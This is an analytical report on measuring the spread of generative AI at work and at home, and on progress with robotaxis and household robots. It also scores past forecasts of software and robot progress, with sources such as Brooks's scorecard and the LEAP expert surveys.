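Bick and colleagues call adoption at work "widespread but shallow". Since August 2025 they have asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they do, and which they use AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one occupation in six has more than 70%. AI use doesn't exceed 70% for any single task. Often, one person uses AI and another with the same job and duties doesn't.

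The economists found that people who use AI for one thing tend to start using it for others, perhaps because they only have to learn it once. If so, people in each occupation will keep using AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve.

AI companies' own records don't settle what work their tools do, even though records should in principle be better than people's memories. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of chats on Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The programs that classify chats have the text of the conversation but usually not the user's job. They put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract, for example, is drafting a legal document, but the chat looks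 like editing. The records also leave out people who don't use the product.

### Why the same hours gave 2% and 4.1%

The 2% starting figure that LEAP showed its panel and the 4.1% that replaced it come from the same survey. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the survey questions. Workers say whether they used AI on one, more than one, or every workday last week. They then say how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

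Suppose someone who works five eight-hour days answers "more than one workday" and "between 15 minutes and 1 hour". That could mean as little as 15 minutes on two days or as much as an hour on four days, which is 1.3% to 10% of the working week. The economists add up the low values and the high values separately for all workers to get a range, and the commonly quoted figure is its midpoint.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) estimated that 0.5–3.5% of US work hours in August 2024 were assisted by generative AI, with a midpoint of 2%. A later version of the paper gave 1–5%. The version that Murphy and colleagues now use gives 1.6–6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

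Three months of real growth can't explain a doubling. The economists also revised the share of workers who had used AI in the past week, from 24.2% in the first version to the 28.2% FRED now shows for the same quarter. That revision accounts for an increase of about a sixth. Most of the rest probably comes from changes in how they convert the answers into hours.

So the share of hours assisted by AI is uncertain by a factor of about four, but its trend is more trustworthy because FRED applies one method throughout. If the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 13% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 23%. The median expert's forecast is 18%, halfway between the two.

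The measure may also miss a shift toward delegating work to AI agents, because it counts time spent "actively using" the tools. A programmer who gives an agent a task and goes to a two-hour meeting might report five minutes. Even so, in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 9.7% at the end of 2025 to 15.1% two quarters later. Some of that rise may be noise, since the share had fallen in the two quarters before it.

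### Firms

Estimates of AI use by American businesses in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. Allen attributes most of the difference to how the surveys count. The Census Bureau counts every firm once and found that about 18% used AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights firms by their number of employees, so its 78% is the share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI. That share includes employees who never use a computer, if their head office has an AI licence.

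The table below uses Allen's data on firm sizes and adoption rates invented for illustration.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Assumed adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 15% |
| 50–249 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 50% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 90% |

In this imaginary economy, 17% of firms use AI, and 63% of employees work for a firm that does. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), the economist John Haltiwanger describes how he and his colleagues adjusted real Census Bureau data by giving more weight to large firms in industries that use AI heavily. The adjustment raised the Bureau's figures to between 50% and 70%, in line with the smaller surveys of executives.

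Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", and the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159%. The increase came from the new wording, which let manufacturers count AI used in departments such as accounting, rather than from any change in the factories.

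Growth since the change has been slow. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter. Restaurants, hotels, shops and haulage companies are well behind, according to Haltiwanger. People deal with these businesses every day, so as customers they may notice little change even while office work changes quickly.

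### Outside the United States

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. The share was 48.4% in Denmark and 17.8% in Romania. In the United States, the share was 54.5% in mid-2025, but that figure leaves out people over 64, which makes the gap with the EU look somewhat larger than it is.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute an important part of the difference in adoption between the United States and Europe to the kinds of workers and firms each has. They also find that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. In the 2024 American survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Employers presumably encourage AI where it is most useful, so encouragement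 can't explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that managers' decisions matter a lot to how fast AI spreads at work.

### Personal computers and the internet

Bick and colleagues compared the spread of AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product for each: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They also reused the wording of old government survey questions about computers, which makes this comparison better than most.

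Generative AI has spread faster than the internet or the PC did. About 20% of people used the internet after two years, and the PC took three years to reach the same share. Generative AI reached 39.5% after two years and 56% after three, according to FRED's current figures. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) extends this claim to other inventions, based on a survey in which 64% of adults had used AI tools in the past month.

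Comparing the spread of AI with that of the PC is difficult because AI arrived on devices and networks people already had. In 1981, a family that wanted IBM's first PC needed more than $1,500 and space for the machine. Trying ChatGPT took a free account and a few minutes. Bick and colleagues themselves think portability and cost probably explain why AI spread faster at home than the PC did.

The choice of starting date also makes AI's spread look faster. Hobbyists were buying personal computers in the 1970s, and programmers were paying for language models before ChatGPT. Counting from an earlier date would make the spread of either technology look slower.

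Like AI software, Facebook ran on equipment its users already owned, so it is a fairer comparison in that respect. It took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But far fewer people were online then, so its billion users were a much larger share of those who could have joined.

Bick and colleagues found that workers took up AI about as fast as they had taken up the PC. This is surprising because employers in the early 1980s had to buy every machine and train people to use it, while AI was available in any office with a browser. Something other than the cost of hardware must be slowing adoption at work, such as the time it takes to learn what the tools are good for or to get permission to use them with customers' data. The PC is a much better precedent for robots than ChatGPT is, because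 robots are also machines that employers have to buy.

### AI companions

Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share uses them for companionship. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* puts use of Character.ai, a service for talking to invented characters, at 3%. Much of the emotional support therefore probably comes from general-purpose chatbots, which a law covering only products sold as companions would miss.

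These figures suggest that LEAP's starting estimate of 6% for daily companionship may be too high. Only about half of chatbot users use them daily for any purpose. If half of those who seek emotional support from chatbots did so daily, they would make up about 5% of adults. Even that seems high, because someone who uses a chatbot for work every day may ask it for comfort only once a month. LEAP's question covered more than emotional support, so 6% could still be right. But if the true share is nearer 3%, it would have to grow fivefold to reach the panel's 15% by 2030.

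Estimates for teenagers depend even more on what the survey asks. The Pew Research Center reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of media, found in a 2025 survey that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, which is very different from confiding in one. The 13% is the more important figure to track, although it also includes teenagers who use companions for entertainment.

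So far, few adults think chatbots have affected their relationships or happiness. The most common answer in Pew's survey was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. People may misjudge these effects, and an average over all adults would hide serious harm to a small number of heavy users.

### Personal agents

An agent with access to someone's email and bank card is more involved in that person's life than a chatbot is. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions, and on 2 December it opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that month that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, all without being asked.

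Meta's competing agent, Muse, spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported in October. That is slightly under 3% of the two countries' population.

Both figures measure access more than use. An account that someone opened and forgot counts the same as one that does a family's weekly shopping. The number of paying ChatGPT users is an upper limit on how many people could have a Dot, and some of those users are on cheaper plans. Better measures would be how many purchases or messages agents complete each week, and how often people let them act without checking first. Agents are at the stage chatbots had reached in early 2023, when the main evidence was sign-ups, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much people would use them.

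### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers are the best group for testing whether heavy use of AI produces results, because they adopted it early and their work leaves records. Findings from two 2026 studies seem to conflict.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo didn't rise.

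In research reported by MIT Sloan in September, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180% increase, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before.

Both findings can be true, because a pull request is an early step and a release is a late one. Before a release, people must still review the code, test it, combine it with everyone else's and decide whether customers want it. If AI speeds up only the writing, work piles up at the next step, as the title of He and colleagues' paper suggests. Their result on quality is encouraging but limited, because a firm undoes a change when somebody notices a serious fault, and reviewers with twice as much to read may notice less. Developers told to double their pull requests can also raise the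 count by splitting one change into two.

Releases and downloads are better measures of how much software reaches daily life than lines of code. A forecaster looking only at programmers' activity would have expected the public to see nearly three times as much new software.

The evidence from other industries is less precise but similar. In the Census Bureau survey that Haltiwanger worked on, conducted from November 2025 to February 2026, about 70% of firms whose workers used AI reported that it only helped people with tasks they already did. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI, and those firms tended to be ones that had made large changes to how they were organised.

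## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasts of household robots and driverless cars have usually been too early, often by many years, while forecasts of what AI software can do have mostly been too late since about 2020. A legislature that adjusted both kinds of forecast in the same direction would therefore get one of them badly wrong.

### A robot in every home

In 2006 South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication wanted to put a robot in every home. National Geographic reported the target date as 2020, while Bill Gates's 2006 essay "A Robot in Every Home", written for *Scientific American*, gave it as 2013. Both dates have passed. Many families in Korea and elsewhere have bought robot vacuum cleaners, but very few own anything like the general helper the ministry had in mind.

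Gates set no date of his own, so nobody can strictly call his forecast wrong. He compared robotics to computing in the mid-1970s, when hobbyists had machines but no common software to run on them. He expected cheaper sensors and shared software to do for robots what they had done for the personal computer. Sensors got cheaper and software improved. But unlike a personal computer, a household robot has to do physical tasks, such as picking up wet plates and stepping over toys, and better software didn't improve its hands. Gates was more accurate in suggesting that future household robots might look so unlike those in science fiction that people wouldn't call them robots, as is the case with robot vacuum cleaners.

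Ten years later, a panel at Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of its One Hundred Year Study on AI. Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* (2016) says the report covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, home robots, health care and education. The panel thought safe and reliable hardware would be one of the biggest challenges of the next 15 years. It expected home robots to stay in narrow jobs because dependable machinery is expensive. With four years to go, its forecast for home robots looks right.

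The same panel did less well on other subjects. It wrongly expected autonomous transport to become commonplace soon. Its chair, the computer scientist Peter Stone, predicted that "specialized AI applications" would become more common and more useful by 2030. They have, but the AI product that spread fastest was a general-purpose chatbot.

The newest of these household forecasts can't be fully checked until 2033. In 2023, researchers from the University of Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo published a survey of 65 AI experts in the United Kingdom and Japan. On average, the experts expected that machines could replace 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks within ten years. Their average estimates for individual tasks ranged from 21% for the physical care of children to 59% for grocery shopping.

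Those percentages describe capability, not adoption. Nobody has published a matching measurement for 2026. Grocery shopping is ahead of the physical chores because an AI agent can already fill an online basket, although a person still drives the delivery van. The average of 39% combines tasks that mostly need software with tasks that need a capable robot, and the two groups may well be automated decades apart.

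### Driverless cars by 2020

Carmakers and technology companies made much firmer promises about self-driving cars. Ford announced in 2016 that it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals into a ride-hailing service by 2021, but its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 without launching the car. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

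In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) reprints a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, was a sceptic from the start, so he may have picked the boldest promises. But he has shown the same list for years, so he couldn't quietly remove any that later succeeded.

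The executives underestimated how many strange situations a car meets. In November 2025 a Waymo robotaxi came down the street outside Brooks's house in San Francisco while a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. The robotaxi tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked towards it until it backed off, and it tried twice more before turning round, probably after a remote worker told it where to go. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move. Each such situation is rare, but a large fleet meets some of them every day, and millions of easy test miles are weak evidence of how the fleet will handle them.

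Mistakes on the road also do far more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024, even though Cruise had been the first company to run regular robotaxis in the centre of a major city.

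In 2017 a self-driving car generally meant one that a family could own and send anywhere. The companies that survived changed the goal, and the phrase now mostly refers to robotaxis supported by remote staff. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so the most optimistic date was right for a small area. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Families still cannot buy a car that needs no driver.

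### Where robotaxis stand in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest robotaxi company in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it operated in 15 American cities at the end of October, with 15 more listed as "up next" and plans for London and Tokyo. Waymo opened its service to everyone in three of the 15, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, only on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

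Waymo doesn't publish its fleet by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 cars. California is the only state with detailed figures on rides, because its Public Utilities Commission makes companies report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses the data for the third quarter. The table compares these figures with those for 2025. The 2025 cities and fleet come from Brooks, and the 2025 California rides are calculated from Hubbard's growth rate.

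| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American cities served | 5 (December) | 15 (October) |
| Cars | about 1,840 (August) | at least 3,800 (September) |
| Rides a week in California | about 238,000 (September) | about 357,000 (September) |

The national number of rides is less certain. Herger guesses 4 million a month, starting from 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That starting figure is too high for the summer, because all of California averaged under 1.3 million a month in July and August. A better estimate starts from the state's 1.53 million rides in September. About 55% of Waymo's cars are in California, so if the others were equally busy, the national total would be about 2.8 million a month, or 650,000 a week. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so the true total is probably lower. Even 650,000 a week would be only one ride for about every 520 Americans.

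Waymo's growth has been uneven. Its rides more than tripled in 2025, as the LEAP experts' path to 2030 required, but in September its California rides were up 50% from a year earlier, a slower rate than the yearly doubling Dan Mayland assumed. The new cities may have brought the national rate closer to doubling. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer, and its California rides fell by 3% from the second quarter to the third. Monthly rides there still reached a record in September, about 8% above April's peak.

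Other companies are well behind Waymo in the United States. At the end of 2025 Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Musk said in October that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, but in November he said instead that the fleet would double, which would have meant about 60. In China, Baidu operates on a similar scale to Waymo and reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

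Robotaxis aren't yet profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, but it also includes other businesses, so Hong's figures don't show Waymo's own loss. Investors are still willing to wait for profits. They put $16 billion into Waymo in February, valuing it at $126 billion, and lenders added $5 billion in October.

One reason for the expense is that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in California without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the company may have added cars faster than customers, or may have been using cars to learn new areas. Human taxi drivers also drive some miles without passengers, but such a large increase while rides were falling suggests that a shortage of cars did not limit growth.

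### How much human help do they need?

Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis become profitable. Companies have been reluctant to publish that rate, but he wrote that people in the field believed a car needed help every few miles. The California data show a much lower rate. Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, which is one every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The two rates may not be comparable, because the commission's count may leave out brief questions that a remote worker answers without the car having to stop.

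The rate per mile didn't improve between the two quarters. If it stays the same, a fleet that drives ten times as far will need roughly ten times as much remote help, though one worker can look after many cars. Waymo also needs people on the street, and pays gig workers around $20 through an app called Honk for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

Remote help is most likely to fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested human confirmation first. They passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road, blocked junctions and added to the traffic jams until Waymo paused the service. The company promised to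 give the cars more information about power cuts so that they would need confirmation less often.

You would not have predicted that afternoon from an average of one stop every 206 miles. A city that relies on robotaxis for much of its transport has to plan for the day when most of them need help at once. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network that the remote workers use.

### Are they safer than human drivers?

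The evidence on safety is much better than the evidence on profit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

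The comparison is imperfect. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. However, the choice of roads may have put Waymo at a disadvantage, because its cars mostly kept to city streets in those years and human crash rates are lower on highways.

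Waymo's own figures are even more favourable. Through March 2026, the company counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and three that happened. A September update raised the reduction to 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). By then the cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and Waymo said they had avoided 841 injury crashes (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

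The company chose the method behind those numbers, but the IIHS result is in the same direction. Neither is enough to show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison.

A fleet can have a good average record and still have a fault that every car shares. Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis in 2026, essentially its entire fleet, because they might drive into construction zones on freeways, according to TechSpot. Every car that runs the same software may misread a row of traffic cones in the same way, whereas one person's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers.

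### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He promised to score them every year until 2050. Most of the predictions included a date before which he thought the event would not happen, and some also included a date by which he thought it would. The table shows some of the predictions that bear on daily life.

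| Event | Brooks's date | What had happened by January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new "next big thing" in AI, after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served five |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something close to it, with remote human help |
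| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | No demonstration |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks |
| Electric cars at 30% of American car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% of sales in 2025 |

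Brooks, whom many readers called a pessimist in 2018, concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His record is impressive, but a "not before" prediction is easier to get right because it fails only if something arrives early. Someone who answered "not before 2050" to everything would have scored nearly as well on robots, but those answers would not have helped anyone plan for them. The predictions that also have a latest date are a much better test, but there are fewer of them.

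He also scores his own predictions, and some of his scores are debatable. He counts large language models as the successor to deep learning, but they are themselves deep neural networks. He deserves more credit for a vaguer part of the prediction, that the next big idea had already been published by 2018. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017. He also predicted that conversational agents that remember long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he marked this as too optimistic. However, ChatGPT had been able to save facts about its users between conversations since 2024. Whether that fulfills the prediction depends on how much understanding he meant by "context".

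The most important case is the taxi that goes anywhere in its area, which reached passengers in San Francisco eight years before Brooks's earliest date. He doesn't accept this as a miss, because people in 2018 expected cars that needed no human help and because Waymo is still less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. He has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but depend on hidden workers. This distinction matters less to a city council than to an investor who wants to know the cost of each ride, because the council has to deal with the same traffic, lost driving jobs and collisions whether or not office workers help the cars.

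Brooks is more open about two things he didn't foresee. He had no idea that language models would be the next big thing. He also didn't predict how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew by about 38% a year, a rate he calls very high for such a complex machine. About half of the launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, mostly Starlink internet satellites, so the company didn't have to wait for customers.

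He remains sceptical about robots. Over the ten years to 2036, he expects the hands of robots in real use to stay far worse than human hands. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to stand near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanism. He built humanoids for decades and now works for a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has unusual experience and a commercial interest in the question.

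### Software ahead of the forecasts

Forecasts of AI software have erred in the other direction. In a paper released in September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on all three benchmarks it checked. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

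Experts also underestimated AI progress in a later survey. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

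That result was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems, so one lucky answer moves the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. As a reader of the institute's announcement noted, the best four earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The new model therefore added just two problems to what AI systems as a group could already solve. The forecast was still clearly too low, but this test alone is not enough to conclude that AI had advanced five years in a month.

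AI passed the public's year-end forecast for METR's measure of task length before the forecasting survey had closed. When LEAP's Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that an AI system could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos result mentioned earlier, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

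Forecasters all expected the figure to at least double by December, but they were wrong about how soon. The experts may be wrong about timing again in their next forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from about three hours to eight takes roughly 1.4 doublings, so the experts were allowing around three years for each doubling, although METR's published figure had just doubled in under three weeks. Part of that jump came from the timing of METR's test of a new model, so the underlying pace was slower, but three years still looks very cautious.

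### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

LEAP also asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven of the hardest problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2030, and about a 60% chance by 2040.

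On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that month that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

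The Brier score introduced earlier puts a number on the experts' surprise. A 20% forecast of an event that happens scores

(0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One poor score doesn't show that the experts reasoned badly, because things with a 20% chance ought to happen one time in five.

The early date makes the forecast look worse. The experts' 20% covered more than five years, and the proof came after little more than one. If they thought it equally likely to arrive at any time in the full period, they gave it only about a 5% chance of arriving by November 2026. A 5% forecast for the shorter period would score 0.90.

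The institute may not be able to enter any of these scores for some time. Clay's rules require a solution to be published in a suitable outlet, such as a respected refereed journal, and then accepted by mathematicians over at least two years before the institute considers a prize. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and Clay awarded the prize in 2010. Lean has removed most of the doubt about whether the new proof is correct, but the two-year wait still applies, and a journal still has to find referees who can follow the argument.

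If LEAP's question depends on Clay's recognition, the event could have happened in 2026 and still not count by the end of 2030. A 20% forecast would then get an excellent score of 0.04 for that deadline, instead of 0.64. Such a rule protects a forecasting contest from announcements that later prove wrong. But a government would be mistaken to wait for the official resolution before updating its view of what AI can do.

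### Famous forecasts and forgotten ones

The pattern of software arriving earlier than forecast and machines arriving later could partly reflect which forecasts people remember. People remember Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis because it was bold and failed publicly. A modest forecast, such as robotaxis in a few cities by 2025, would be easier to forget. A fair test needs a list of forecasts chosen before the results were known, and no good list exists for household robots.

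Forecasters can also look wise when people remember only the predictions that came true. In 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 979 experts what life with AI would be like in 2030. One of them, the writer Judith Donath, predicted in Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) that people would consider a "bot confidant" essential to their psychological well-being. ChatGPT came out four years later, and one in ten American adults now uses a chatbot for emotional support. "Essential" still looks too strong, but the prediction was striking. Among 979 answers, though, a few will look prophetic by luck. The survey's headline result, that 63% expected most people to be better off, is too vague to score.

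Many software forecasts also set dates that were far too early. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton's date was much more accurate for AI's ability to find certain diseases in scans than for the disappearance of the profession, which also involves talking to other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. The Falcon 9 rocket, by contrast, is a physical machine that spread faster than an expert expected.

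A more serious problem is that different kinds of people made the two sets of forecasts. The failed dates for robots and cars came mostly from ambitious governments and from companies selling products, while the low forecasts for software came from panels that had no product to sell and a reason to be accurate. If promoters always predict dates that are too early and panels always predict dates that are too late, the same pattern would appear even if software and machines advanced at the same speed.

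Comparing similar forecasters avoids some of this problem. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic about recent AI capability, but the executives on Brooks's list were wrong in every car forecast that had come due. The Stanford panel, which had nothing to sell, was roughly right about home robots, too early about cars, and didn't foresee the general-purpose chatbot. Both comparisons suggest that the difference between software and machines is real. There is also good reason to expect it, because a software developer can test a program millions of times a day, accept that it sometimes fails, and send an improved version to everyone overnight. A robot developer has to run slower tests in the physical world, where a failure can injure somebody.

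The record is much weaker evidence about how large the correction should be. A few dozen forecasts, many of them about the same handful of companies, can't support a rule such as "add ten years to any date for a robot". They also cover a period when the machines mostly didn't work. Once a machine works and its maker has money to expand, sceptics can underestimate its progress as badly as enthusiasts once overestimated it. In January 2026 Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten American cities by the end of the year, and it was in fifteen by October.

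## When will robots be able to work in ordinary homes?

In September 2026, a humanoid from the American company Figure completed 56% of the chores it attempted in 30 homes it had never entered before. That is a large advance on what robots could do a year earlier, but few people would keep a household machine that failed nearly half the time. The best-known humanoid on sale for homes relies on remote workers to steer it through chores it can't yet do alone.

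### From camera images to movements

The most common type of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers started with a Google model that could already interpret text and images, then trained it largely on recordings that pair a robot's camera footage with the movements the robot made.

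If someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen, a planning model breaks the job into smaller instructions, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the cameras should see once the door is open. The main model takes in the instruction, any generated pictures, the positions of the robot's joints and the views from up to four cameras, including frames from the past few seconds. It produces 50 small movement commands, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model produces a new set from fresh images.

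Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, c)

over all the recordings. Here a stands for the recorded movements, o for the recent images and joint positions, and c for the instruction and other context. π is the probability the model gives to those movements, so training makes the model more likely to move as the recorded robot did.

The part of the model that produces movements starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into one plausible movement. It avoids predicting the average movement because, if half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average would hit the cup.

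The recordings also include clumsy attempts and failures. People mark any mistakes and score the quality from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

### Why unfamiliar homes are difficult

This kind of training rewards movements that suit the recorded situations, but those movements may not work in others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot trained to pick up red pencils, which should also be able to pick up blue ones and cope when a pencil has moved or the light has changed. In a home, all of these change at once. Errors can also compound, because a slightly wrong movement leaves the robot in a situation less like those it was trained on, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong.

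Warehouse operators can remove much of this variety by design, but families can't. As Epoch AI notes in its 2026 assessment of robots, nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. Handling objects also requires more precision than moving around. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass.

Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90% for many tasks the robot had trained on and 60–80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a new type of robot. The real drop may be larger, because their training data is so varied that they can't be sure which tasks were new.

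Some of the failures come from the hardware. In one test, π0.7 folded shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms and succeeded 80% of the time, although its training data included no laundry tasks with those arms. Ten expert human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time, so better AI alone might not have helped much on that task.

Longer new tasks were harder. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone just asked it to, but it could load the fryer when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Owners might one day teach robots chores by talking them through the steps.

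### Epoch AI's ratings

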